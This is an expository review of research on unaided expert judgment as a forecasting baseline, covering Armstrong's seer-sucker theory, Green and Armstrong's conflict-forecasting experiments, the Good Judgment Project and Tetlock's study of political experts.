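# Unaided expert judgment as a forecasting baseline

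## What Armstrong meant by unaided expert judgment

Unaided expert judgment is a forecast that an expert makes by thinking about the situation, without a structured method. A doctor who estimates how long a patient will stay in hospital makes such a forecast, and so does a diplomat who predicts that a round of talks will fail. Researchers compare its accuracy with that of other methods by checking forecasts against what later happened. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, and his co-authors, chiefly Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe, concluded that unaided judgment is the least accurate way to forecast when a situation is complex and uncertain and the expert rarely learns how earlier forecasts turned out.

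People often confuse that claim with two others: that experts forecast no better than novices, and that nobody forecasts better than a simple rule such as "next year will be like this year". An economist could forecast better than a student but worse than a panel of economists who answered a questionnaire, and the panel could forecast worse than the simple rule. Armstrong's early evidence mostly concerns novices and his later advice mostly concerns methods, so it matters which claim a given study supports.

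### A definition by absence

Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in the encyclopedia entry *Forecasting Principles*, call a forecast unaided if the experts did not derive it with a structured method, regardless of how much they know or how long they think. According to Armstrong (2001), in *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, a list of 139 principles, a structured method must consist of systematic, detailed steps that someone else could replicate. Green and Armstrong's 2007 audit of climate forecasts used a wider definition of unaided judgment.

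Green and colleagues use a different term, "expert forecasting", for forecasts obtained in a structured way from two or more experts. The organiser recruits experts with varied knowledge, tests the questions, and decides beforehand how to combine the answers, for instance by taking the median. One such method is Delphi, an expert survey with two or more anonymous rounds, between which the experts receive a summary of the forecasts and the reasons for them. Green and colleagues allow a single round when the experts all have much the same information.

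The same opinions can therefore count as unaided judgment or as an expert survey, depending on how they are collected and combined. Ten economists who each tell a reporter where inflation is heading have made ten unaided judgments. If they answer the same pretested written question, and an organiser takes the median by a rule fixed in advance, the result is an expert survey, and Armstrong's verdict on unaided judgment does not apply to it directly. Each economist still arrives at a number by unaided thought, so the survey can correct only the errors that can be reduced by how the question is asked and how the answers are combined.

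Armstrong's earlier classifications distinguished less sharply between unaided judgment and structured ways of using experts. In *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, Armstrong (1999) sorted forecasting into 11 approaches with a single branch for expert opinions, though he did describe Delphi as a structured procedure. *Principles of Forecasting*, the 2001 handbook he edited, has a part called "Expert Opinions", with chapters on improving judgment, its reliability, decomposition (breaking a problem into parts) and Delphi, but no part on unaided judgment. Later, in *Demand Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2012) listed unaided judgment and expert surveys separately among 17 categories of method. The later checklist in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, which Armstrong and Green also put on ForecastingPrinciples.com, has 15 approved methods, including "Expert surveys (Delphi,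 etc.)" but not unaided judgment.

### The seer-sucker review

The claim goes back to a magazine article, *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980). Armstrong reviewed studies from finance, psychology, medicine, sport and other fields and concluded that expertise beyond a minimal level is of little value in forecasting change. The name comes from his quip that, whatever the evidence against seers, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers". He drew accuracy as a curve that rises with expertise at first, then stops rising at a level of expertise that people can reach quickly and easily. He thought accuracy might even fall past that point. He advised clients to hire the cheapest expert.

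Austin Grigg's study fits the curve best. Psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients, then predicted how each client would fill out three personality tests. The psychologists and trainees did equally well, and both did better than the undergraduates. In a study by Johnston and McNeal, 12 health professionals predicted the length of hospital stay for 379 mental patients. Their accuracy ranged from 63% to 86%, and the more experienced professionals did no better. In the best-known case, Alfred Cowles checked the forecasts of Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for predicting the stock market. Hamilton forecast 90 changes in the market between 1902 and 1929 and got 45 right.

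Some of these studies are more relevant than others. Cowles had no novices to compare with Hamilton, so his result bears on whether a famous expert beat chance but not on how accuracy changes with expertise. It also comes from the stock market, where prices already reflect much of what experts know. Armstrong himself said that most of the evidence came from finance, which is an awkward base for a theory about experts in general. Levy and Ulman's study hardly concerns forecasting. They asked mental health workers, students and people with no such experience to tell 48 psychiatric patients from 48 other people by their paintings. Everyone beat chance and experience did not help, but the task was a judgment about the present, which Armstrong had set aside as something experts may do well.

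Armstrong also reported three studies in which experts did better, each time by a little:

- Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick (1950) found a small but statistically significant correlation between expertise and accuracy when 26 experts in the social and natural sciences forecast 123 events in their fields.
- Wise (1976) examined 1,556 predictions published in the United States between 1890 and 1940. People with experience in the relevant field did slightly better than outsiders.
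- Winkler (1971) found sportswriters a little better than graduate students and faculty at forecasting football scores, and bookmakers slightly better than the sportswriters.

Armstrong thought that an advantage visible only in large samples is of no practical use to someone hiring a single expert. That seems fair for such a client, but less fair as a general dismissal, since a small edge adds up for anyone who relies on many forecasts. He also thought it unlikely that journals simply prefer surprising results, because when Michael Mahoney sent 75 referees versions of a paper that differed only in their results, the referees favoured the version that agreed with common belief.

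Near the end, Armstrong admitted that the conditions under which the theory holds "are not well known" and that it might not apply to all areas of forecasting. Later citations tend to omit this. He wanted to put the burden of proof on the experts. He also recommended consulting at least three independent experts, preferably six to ten, which is already partly an expert survey. None of the studies, as he reports them, compares an unaided expert with a structured method, so the ranking of methods needed other evidence.

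### When it works, and how the wording hardened

Green and colleagues say conditions favour unaided judgment when the forecaster expects only small changes, knows the situation well and gets good feedback on accuracy. Their examples are weather forecasting, sports betting and bidding in bridge. In all three, people make the same sort of forecast repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right.

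Some evidence favours judgment. Armstrong (2001), in *Selecting Forecasting Methods*, another chapter of the handbook, summarised 27 studies in which data were few and the expected changes small. Judgment was more accurate than quantitative methods in 17 of them, equally accurate in three and less accurate in seven. A laboratory study by Bailey and Gupta shows roughly how much data it takes to remove this advantage. They asked 77 people to predict how long groups would take to assemble a construction toy on later trials, and compared the predictions with two statistical learning curves. The people were more accurate when they had two or four earlier trials to go on, but there was little difference with six, and the learning curves were more accurate with eight.

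Armstrong and Green state the unfavourable conditions most bluntly in their checklist paper. They write that expertise and experience are on their own "of no apparent value" when there are two or more important causes and experts do not get frequent, well-summarised feedback. Almost anything worth forecasting, including the weather, has at least two important causes. The value of an expert's unaided judgment must therefore depend mainly on feedback, so the practical question is how often that expert has made this kind of forecast and seen the result.

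The 2001 handbook contains less of this than one would guess from the later papers. In the chapter on selecting methods, Armstrong wrote that structured methods "tend to be more accurate than unstructured ones". *Standards and Practices* recommends structured methods when accuracy is a key criterion and the situation is complex, and Armstrong rated the evidence for this principle as strong, citing his own 1985 book. He used the phrase "unaided judgment" there when he remarked that people who rely on it compare alternative policies poorly, for which he offered only anecdotal evidence. His chart for choosing a method includes expert forecasting, for cases where data are insufficient, no large change is likely and the forecasts are few. The same chapter reports a study in which experts predicted better than voters. James Lemert asked 58 political experts to predict two Oregon referendums in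 1982, both nearly tied, and 73% and 90% of them called the results correctly, compared with 63% and 61% of 283 voters.

By 2012 Green and Armstrong were writing that experts' judgments are "of little value" in uncertain and complex situations. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) made "Avoid unaided judgment" one of its 28 guidelines. Its table of evidence lists a 45% reduction in error for this guideline, but that figure comes from one paper. Only two papers bear on the guideline, compared with 18 on combining independent forecasts from several judges. This count somewhat understates the evidence, because studies of particular structured methods, which the table lists under other guidelines, often used unaided judgment as the comparison. Still, the evidence against any use of unaided judgment is narrower than the guideline's place in a checklist suggests. Armstrong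 and Green also cite Philip Tetlock's 20-year study of expert predictions in support.

### Why experts go wrong

*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) sets out the psychological reasons most fully. It is about strikes, takeovers and wars, but most of the argument also applies to other complex situations.

One reason is that judgment is unreliable, meaning roughly that an expert might not give the same forecast again from the same information. Thomas Stewart, in the 2001 handbook, wrote that judgmental forecasts are unreliable when the task is complex, the environment is uncertain, or the expert gathers or weighs information subjectively. In an example from Green and Armstrong's 2012 paper, seven software professionals estimated the effort that six projects would take, and did so again a month or more later. The median difference between their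 two estimates was 50%.

Inconsistency probably doesn't cause most of the error in expert forecasts, however. A method called judgmental bootstrapping fits a regression to an expert's past forecasts and then uses the equation to forecast in the expert's place. The equation applies the expert's view of what matters the same way every time. Its forecasts were more accurate than the expert's in eight of 11 comparisons, but Armstrong and Green put the typical reduction in error at only about 6%.

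Reliance on memory may be one reason unaided judgment goes wrong. In complicated situations, people judge an outcome likely if they can easily recall or imagine something similar, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. Green and Armstrong give the example of the American withdrawal from Vietnam, which comes to mind so readily that people expect wars to end badly. The cases people remember best are often unusual, so they are a poor sample of what normally happens.

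When an outcome depends on several steps, people also tend to pick the most likely result at each early step and then treat it as certain. Suppose that an invasion, its success, a declaration of war and a counter-attack each have a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, but someone who treats the first three steps as certain will put it at 0.8. When new information arrives, people usually revise their forecasts less than Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, would require.

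Practice might correct some of this if experts could see their mistakes, but in conflicts they often cannot. The outcome may take years, by which time the expert has moved to another job, and the next conflict looks different. An adversary may also leak false information. The worst obstacle to learning is that a forecast can change what happens. If a government acts to prevent a predicted attack and no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the prediction was wrong.

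Even clear feedback may not be enough, because people resist it. Green and Armstrong cite Tetlock's 1999 finding that experts have excellent defences against evidence that their forecasts were wrong. Armstrong's 1980 review relied on an experiment by Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them test other triples to discover it. The rule was "increasing numbers", but only about a quarter found it, since most people tried triples that fitted their first guess. About half of those who were told their guess was wrong kept trying to confirm it.

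Experts and novices share most of these failings. These explain why intuition does badly in complex situations and why long experience adds little to it, but not why experts would do worse than novices. Only resistance to contrary evidence could make accuracy fall as expertise rises, and the support for that is thin. Armstrong cited a study by George Strickler, who found that people with high expertise rejected valid evidence against their views, while people with much less expertise used it and improved.

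### What to compare the experts with

An accuracy figure means little by itself. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, based any test on comparison with reasonable alternatives. The studies of expert forecasts use four simple alternatives.

Chance is the score that random guessing would get, so 25% on a question with four possible answers. It is the lowest standard, and an expert who doesn't beat it has shown no knowledge of the future. Novices, usually students, are harder to beat, and comparing experts with them is the only one of the four comparisons that isolates the value of expertise. A novice with a good written description of the case knows quite a lot, so a tie between experts and novices can mean that the description contained most of the useful information.

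Two mechanical rules apply to quantities measured over time. The no-change forecast uses the latest value, so if unemployment is 6%, the forecast is 6%. Trend extrapolation continues the recent rate of change, so if unemployment rose from 5% to 6% over the past year, the forecast for next year is 7%. Witt and Witt reviewed tourism forecasting and found that the no-change forecast, despite its simplicity, was typically more accurate than the alternatives, including commercial econometric models.

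Trend extrapolation is riskier. Green and colleagues would use it only when a series has shown a long, steady trend with little variation. In less certain cases, Armstrong and Green advise shrinking the trend toward no change, which cut errors by almost 5% on average in ten comparisons. When a series is moving in the opposite direction from the one experts on the subject expect, they advise dropping the trend and forecasting no change. That rule alone reduced errors by more than 40% in forecasts six years ahead. It requires an expert to say which way the series ought to go, though not how far.

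## Experiments comparing unaided experts with structured methods

The most direct evidence against unaided expert judgment comes from a study of eight real conflicts, including a pay strike, a takeover bid and two countries close to war. Green and Armstrong described each conflict in two pages or less, disguising those that people might recognise, and asked experts and students to choose the actual decision from a list of three to six options. The same conflicts were also used to test two structured methods, so all three approaches can be compared on the same case.

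### Experts, students and guessing

Green and Armstrong recruited the experts by email and matched them to the conflicts. Industrial relations specialists received the disputes between employers and staff, for example, and specialists in conflict management received all eight conflicts. The students sat in lecture theatres and earned $20. With each conflict weighted equally, the 106 expert forecasts were right 32% of the time and the 169 student forecasts 29%. Picking at random would have been right 28% of the time. Audiences at the researchers' talks had guessed that experts would be right 45% of the time and novices 30%.

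The averages hide a wide spread. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each conflict, including those from the two structured methods.

| Conflict | Chance | Students | Unaided experts | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telco takeover | 25 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| 55% pay plan | 25 | 27 | 18 | 57 | 60 |
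| Personal grievance | 25 | 44 | 31 | 36 | 60 |
| Zenith investment | 33 | 29 | 36 | 38 | 59 |
| Distribution channel | 33 | 5 | 38 | 50 | 75 |
| Water dispute | 33 | 45 | 50 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' dispute | 33 | 68 | 73 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 29 | 32 | 46 | 62 |

None of the experts forecast the telco takeover correctly, while 11 of 15 were right about the nurses' dispute. Without the nurses' dispute, the experts' average accuracy would be about 26%, a little below chance. Their small lead over the students is also fragile. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added another 185 student forecasts, which raised the students' accuracy to 31%.

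Experience did not improve accuracy. Experts with less than five years in conflict management were right in 36% of forecasts, and those with more in 29%. Confident forecasts were not more accurate either. According to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a press release from INFORMS, the American operations research society, 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and 35 low-confidence ones were 41% accurate. These gaps are too small for samples of this size to show that experience or confidence reduces accuracy, but neither would have helped a client choose between these experts.

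### Three aids that made little difference

Green and Armstrong tested whether students forecast better when they think about a class of similar cases instead of a single one, as Kahneman and Tversky had proposed. They asked some students how many of 100 similar situations would end in each of the listed ways, and took the most frequent outcome as the forecast. Accuracy was 33%, the same as for students who just picked the likeliest decision.

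Another common piece of advice is to imagine yourself in the other party's position. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for much of the Vietnam War, thought he would have made better decisions if he had done so. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this advice in *Role thinking* with 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates, using nine conflicts. The naval students' forecasts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates' 33%, compared with 28% for chance.

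The 23 game theorists Green recruited made 101 forecasts about conflicts, and 31% were right. Green's audiences expected game theorists to do best, with 50% right. As far as Green could tell, none of the game theorists built a formal model, so the result reflects their judgment and leaves game theory itself largely untested.

### Structured analogies

Daniel Kahneman once asked a team designing a school curriculum how long it would take to finish a proposal. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40% of such teams had given up and that the others had all taken at least seven years. He had known this when he made his first guess but had not used it. The project took eight years.

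*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) turned this kind of recall into a fixed procedure called structured analogies. An organiser describes the situation and recruits experts, preferably five or more. Each expert lists similar past cases, notes how they resemble the present one and how they differ, rates their similarity from 0 to 10, and matches each case's ending to one of the possible outcomes. The organiser, rather than the expert, then makes the forecast, using the outcome matched to the expert's top-rated case.

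The telco takeover illustrates the procedure and is a case in which it failed. "Expander", an American telephone company, offered $43 a share for its smaller rival "Localville", about 40% above the market price. Localville's board refused and wanted to sell only its mobile business, which Expander had already declined to buy separately. The four options were that the bid would fail completely, Expander would buy the mobile business alone, the takeover would succeed at about the offer price, or it would succeed at a substantial premium. The real companies were Alltel and CenturyTel, and Alltel eventually paid $1.65 billion for the mobile business.

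One expert, with more than 20 years' experience of conflict management, listed three analogies and rated their similarity to the conflict: a bank takeover (8), an ordered merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The expert matched the bank takeover to success at about the offer price, so that became the forecast, and it was wrong. The facility merger, rated least similar, would have given the correct forecast. Only one of the 12 structured-analogies forecasts for this conflict was correct.

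The method averaged 46% against the unaided experts' 32% and did better in seven of the eight conflicts (p = 0.04, one-tailed). About three quarters of the total gain came from two conflicts, the water dispute and the 55% pay plan.

Using a rule to turn the experts' analogies into forecasts seems to have helped. After completing the exercise, the experts also made their own predictions, which were 42% accurate. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the expert's own analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the rule applied to the same analogies. The choice of rule also mattered. Green and Armstrong tried four others that pooled all the experts' analogies, and these were only 39% or 40% accurate. They had chosen the original rule before testing accuracy, but an organiser who chose an equally sensible alternative would have seen about half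 the gain.

The most quoted result is the 60% accuracy of experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. That figure is based on 23 forecasts, fewer than three per conflict. An organiser can apply the same filter before the outcome is known, so it can be used to choose experts. The result is weaker as evidence for the method, because experts who pass the filter might also forecast better unaided, and nobody tested that.

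The comparison group is also a problem. Of the 106 "unaided" forecasts, 44 came from experts who had been asked for analogies and could not think of any, including all the unaided forecasts for the telco takeover and the water dispute. Green and Armstrong defended counting these forecasts as unaided on the ground that they were slightly more accurate than the rest, so including them favoured unaided judgment. But this also removed from the analogies group everyone for whom the method had failed. Returning the 44 forecasts to that group leaves only six conflicts that allow a comparison. For those six, the published figures work out at roughly 43% accuracy for the analogies group and 32% for unaided judgment, a somewhat smaller advantage than originally reported.

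### Simulated interaction

Simulated interaction uses no experts, except perhaps to help write the description. People play the parties to the conflict, and their decision is the forecast. In the telco case, some students played Localville's chairman, who wanted to protect jobs in his home town, and its chief executive, while others played the heads of Expander. Each player read a role and the common description, then negotiated until the group reached a decision, which typically takes 30 to 60 minutes. Four of the ten groups settled on a sale of the mobile business alone, which none of the eight unaided experts or seven game theorists had predicted.

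Green obtained 105 such forecasts across the eight conflicts, and 62% were right. They were more accurate than the unaided experts' forecasts in every conflict. The groups' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight. If the conflicts are at all representative, a company facing a hostile bid would learn more from a few groups of students than from a specialist's opinion. However, the method only applies where identifiable parties interact, so it cannot forecast an inflation rate, for example.

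### What the percentages mean

The gain from structured analogies sounds very different depending on how one states it. Going from 32% to 46% correct is a rise of 14 percentage points. It is also about 44% more correct forecasts, since 14/32 = 0.44. And it is about 21% fewer errors, because the share of wrong forecasts falls from 68% to 54% and 14/68 = 0.21. In general, with accuracies in percent,

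error reduction = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (100 − old accuracy).

Whenever the old accuracy is below 50%, the gain in correct forecasts will look bigger than the cut in errors.

For simulated interaction, the same formula gives (62 − 32)/68, or 44% fewer errors than unaided experts made. The published figures are 47% and 57%. Green's figure of 47% is correct, but it compares the students' role-playing with the game theorists' forecasts, and it averages the reductions for the eight conflicts. INFORMS repeated it without stating the baseline. Armstrong (2002) gave an earlier figure of 44% in *Assessing Game Theory*, but that also uses game theorists as the baseline, so its agreement with the calculation above is a coincidence.

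Green and Armstrong's paper on demand forecasting and Armstrong and Green's checklist paper both give the 57% figure as a comparison with unaided experts, and both cite Green's 2005 paper as the source. The 2005 paper doesn't contain it, and averaging conflict by conflict gives about 45%. The 57% is probably a mistake, and 44% or 45% is the number to use.

Results for structured analogies have been reported in a similar way. The checklist paper describes their forecasts as 41% more accurate than unaided judgment, which is close to the 44% above. The demand forecasting paper calls the same 41% an error reduction, although the original study put the error reduction at 21%. The mistake matters because Armstrong and Green go on to report an average error reduction of about 40% over ten tests of structured analogies, and eight of those tests appear to be the eight conflicts. With a 21% reduction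 for each conflict, the average would be closer to 25%.

### How far the conflict results carry

Green acknowledges, both alone and with Armstrong, that eight conflicts is a small sample, and some cells of the table contain only eight forecasts. The experts volunteered and chose which conflicts to answer, and the researchers did not assign them to methods at random. Scoring was also less clear-cut than the percentages make it look. Five raters compared the options with what had happened, and for three of the conflicts most of them thought that no option matched completely.

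The cases had to be disguised because an expert who recognises a past case already knows the answer, but the disguise also removes most of what a specialist on that case would know. A telecoms analyst in 2001 would have known things about Alltel's managers and their earlier deals that no two-page summary contains. So the study tests whether general experience of conflicts helps someone interpret an unfamiliar brief. It provides little evidence about analysts who have followed one company or government for years. Experts and students tied near chance, whereas they would have tied at a high score if the brief had held all the useful information and people could use it.

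Role-playing's advantage does not seem to depend on the researchers having picked conflicts with surprising endings. Green tested this indirectly by splitting the conflicts into the four that game theorists found easiest and the four they found hardest. Role-playing cut the game theorists' errors by 49% in the easy conflicts and 45% in the hard ones.

Green and Armstrong were testing methods that they had developed or promoted, so outside tests are valuable. A few exist, with mixed results. Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 123 people how long they would need for a computer assignment. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less over-optimistic, especially if they spelled out the connection, and were twice as likely to finish within their estimate. McIntyre, Achabal and Miller used a related technique to forecast sales during promotions of two products, and it did no better than an expert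 buyer. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer forecast box-office revenue for 19 films from similar earlier films, with less than half the error of regression models, but this result does not show how the method compares with expert judgment.

In 2015, Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues came closest to replicating the conflict study. They forecast the effects of incentives for students to buy laptops and of an internet safety certificate for parents. According to Armstrong and Green, structured analogies had 8% less error than unaided judgment. An 8% reduction in the error of a quantity is not strictly comparable with the conflict study's 21% reduction in wrong choices from a list, but it suggests that the conflict study's figure is on the high side. Nikolopoulos later worked with Konstantia Litsiou on a comparison of judgmental methods for megaprojects.

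### Delphi, decomposition and bootstrapping

The evidence for Delphi covers more studies, but none of the 24 comparisons described here tests it against a lone expert. Rowe and Wright's review, as Armstrong and Green summarise it, found Delphi more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, about equal in two and worse in one. Compared with expert surveys that had no feedback between rounds, Delphi was better in 12 of 16 studies, equal in two and worse in two. A survey is already a structured method, so those 16 studies measure what the extra rounds add to it. The review's tallies, as quoted, don't give the size of the gains.

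Decomposition cut error by 42% over three studies in which people estimated a hard quantity either directly or by estimating its parts and multiplying them. The participants were ordinary experimental subjects, not experts. One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, which is a recorded fact rather than a forecast. Green and Armstrong say the 42% applies when people are very uncertain about the quantity, and that decomposition helps most with numbers above a million. An expert who already has a fair idea of the total should therefore expect less from it.

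Judgmental bootstrapping, which fits a regression to an expert's own past forecasts, gives the small gain of about 6% already mentioned. It tied with unaided judgment in two comparisons and lost in one, where the experts had relied on an irrelevant variable that the equation then applied consistently. Expert systems, programs that follow the steps an expert describes, did better than unaided judgment in a review of 15 comparisons. In the two studies that Armstrong and Green single out, the systems' error was 10% lower for gas and 5% lower for catalogue sales.

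### The Good Judgment Project

The best-controlled test of aids to judgment came from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, in which five university groups competed to predict world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments as part of its entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports two years of results on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

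In the first year the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork. Some received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some discussed the questions online in teams of up to 25. Another 653 volunteers traded in prediction markets. The volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree, but the project did not select them for subject knowledge, so the experiment isolates the effect of the aids, not expertise.

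The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

These were the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

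| Condition | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Team, probability training | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Superforecaster teams | – | 0.19 |

Training alone, which took 45 minutes, lowered the score by 8% to 10%. Teamwork alone lowered it by about 18%, though team members also had some instruction in how to work together. The two combined lowered it by 25% in the first year and 28% in the second. The effects varied over the life of a question. In the first week of second-year questions, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones (0.40 against 0.38). In the last week of first-year questions, trained teams scored 0.19 and untrained individuals 0.31.

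Seeing other people's forecasts without discussing them helped less than joining a team. This arrangement resembles Delphi without the reasons. In the middle weeks of the first year, untrained volunteers who could see the spread of others' forecasts scored 0.39, barely better than the 0.40 of those who could not.

The last row of the table shows the superforecasters. After the first year, Mellers and colleagues took the 60 best performers, five from each condition, and put them in five elite teams of 12, a practice they call tracking. The superforecasters scored 0.19 in the middle weeks, about a third lower than the trained teams, and 0.07 in the last week, against 0.16 for the trained teams. They didn't slip back toward the average, as they should have if luck had produced their first-year results. But the project had no comparable group of top performers working alone, so the experiment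 cannot separate the benefit of elite teams from the ability their members already had.

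## The record of expert forecasts in politics and climate

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some twenty years collecting forecasts from people whose jobs required subject knowledge, and published the results as *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. He later led the Good Judgment Project, which did not choose its volunteers for such knowledge. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Global Warming*, cited Tetlock's book when they argued that the leading forecasts of climate change were no better than opinion. Enough time has passed to check that claim too.

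### How Tetlock scored the forecasts

Tetlock's 284 experts all commented or advised on politics or the economy as part of their work. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, according to Collins's summary of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

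Most questions had three possible answers. For example, a government might lose, keep or gain strength at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The experts divided ten points among the three answers to show how likely they thought each was. Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), put the total at about 28,000 predictions, probably because they counted each question once rather than each of its three probabilities.

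Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is how much higher a forecaster's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that do not. Suppose ten governments face elections and four of them fall. Anna gives every government a 40% chance of falling. Ben gives five governments, including the four that fall, an 80% chance and the other five no chance. Carla picks the same five but says they are all certain to fall.

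To compute the usual measures, put forecasts with the same stated probability p into one group. Let n be the number of forecasts in a group, o the share of its events that happened, b the share that happened overall, and N the total number of forecasts. Then, summing over the groups,

calibration error = Σ n(p − o)² / N

discrimination = Σ n(o − b)² / N

| Forecaster | Chance of falling | Calibration error | Discrimination |
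|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% for all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 0% for five | 0 | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% for five, 0% for five | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which governments are in danger. Carla knows as much as Ben but is overconfident. The maximum possible discrimination here is b(1 − b), or 0.24, so Ben's and Carla's forecasts each account for two thirds of the variability in the outcomes.

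### Experts against chance, students and models

Tetlock represented chance as an imaginary dart-throwing chimp that gives each of the three answers the same probability. The average expert did only slightly better than the chimp, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. One reason is that the experts expected too much change. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book of the same name, LeCompte reports that they gave too little probability to the status quo, and that specialists made this mistake more than non-specialists did.

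The most sophisticated statistical models explained 47% of the variability in outcomes on average, while the best human forecasters could explain hardly more than 20%, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Book review expert political judgment* (2019). Those models predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Such data exist for growth or inflation, but not for whether a particular president will survive a coup. In a later paper, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock call geopolitics "algorithm-unfriendly" for a similar reason.

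Specialists did about as well as the people Tetlock called dilettantes, who were professionals forecasting outside their own field. Tetlock concluded that there was no reason to think distinguished political scientists were any better at reading a situation than "attentive readers of the New York Times", a line Menand quoted in his *New Yorker* review, *Everybody's an Expert*. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the comparison, because the dilettantes were not members of the public.

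Undergraduates at Berkeley did much worse than the experts and even worse than chance, a result that Collins says commentators on the book rarely mention. Tschoegl and Armstrong wrote, correctly, that the experts barely outperformed "informed non-experts". In the climate paper of the same year, Green and Armstrong left out the word "informed", which wrongly implies that the experts were compared with the general public rather than with other professionals. They added that research since 1980 had provided much more evidence that expert forecasts were "of no value".

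The popular summary that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimps also understates what the experts knew. According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, the experts' "sure things" happened about 73% of the time, while events they gave little or no chance happened about 15% of the time. Random guessing would not produce that difference. The experts' problem was mostly overconfidence, as Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*: when they were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time.

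Overconfidence can cancel nearly all the benefit of such knowledge. Of the events that the experts nearly ruled out, 15% happened. If we treat their forecasts as zero for simplicity, their average squared error is 0.15. The chimp's 33% gives 0.15 × (2/3)² + 0.85 × (1/3)², or about 0.16, which is almost as good. Had the experts said 15%, their error would have been about 0.13. A client who knows an expert's record can make this correction without the expert's help.

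### Foxes and hedgehogs

The average combines two groups that performed differently. The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, but not in political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock took his names for the styles, hedgehog and fox, from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere with great confidence. Foxes, as Tetlock puts it in the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, "know many little things", draw on many traditions and readily admit doubt. Hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rules, though not by much, but did worse than the statistical models.

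Foxes learned more from their mistakes. When events went against their forecasts, they changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes's theorem required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. If an expert's confidence in a theory ought to fall from 80% to 30%, a typical fox would end up at about 50% and a typical hedgehog at about 70%. When events went their way, hedgehogs moved 80% of the required amount. This is much better evidence of resistance to unwelcome facts than Armstrong had in 1980. LeCompte also reports that hedgehogs were notably weak at long-range forecasts in their own specialities. This partly supports Armstrong's suspicion that accuracy can fall as expertise rises, but only for hedgehogs.

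Averaging removed most of the difference in accuracy between hedgehogs and foxes. Collins reports that the two groups' average forecasts were similarly accurate, with the hedgehogs' average beating 95% of individual hedgehogs and the foxes' average beating about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs make extreme mistakes in opposite directions, which cancel out when averaged. Choosing a fox over a hedgehog is therefore useful when consulting only one expert, but makes little difference when averaging many.

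One structured exercise made the foxes less accurate. Tetlock asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked them again with the outcomes split into detailed scenarios involving separatist election wins, referendums and recessions. Their probabilities for all the outcomes added up to 1 at first, as they should, but after the split they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes, who could imagine a way for almost anything to happen. When the experts adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, the foxes' accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Armstrong's general advice to use structured methods should therefore be limited to methods that have worked in tests.

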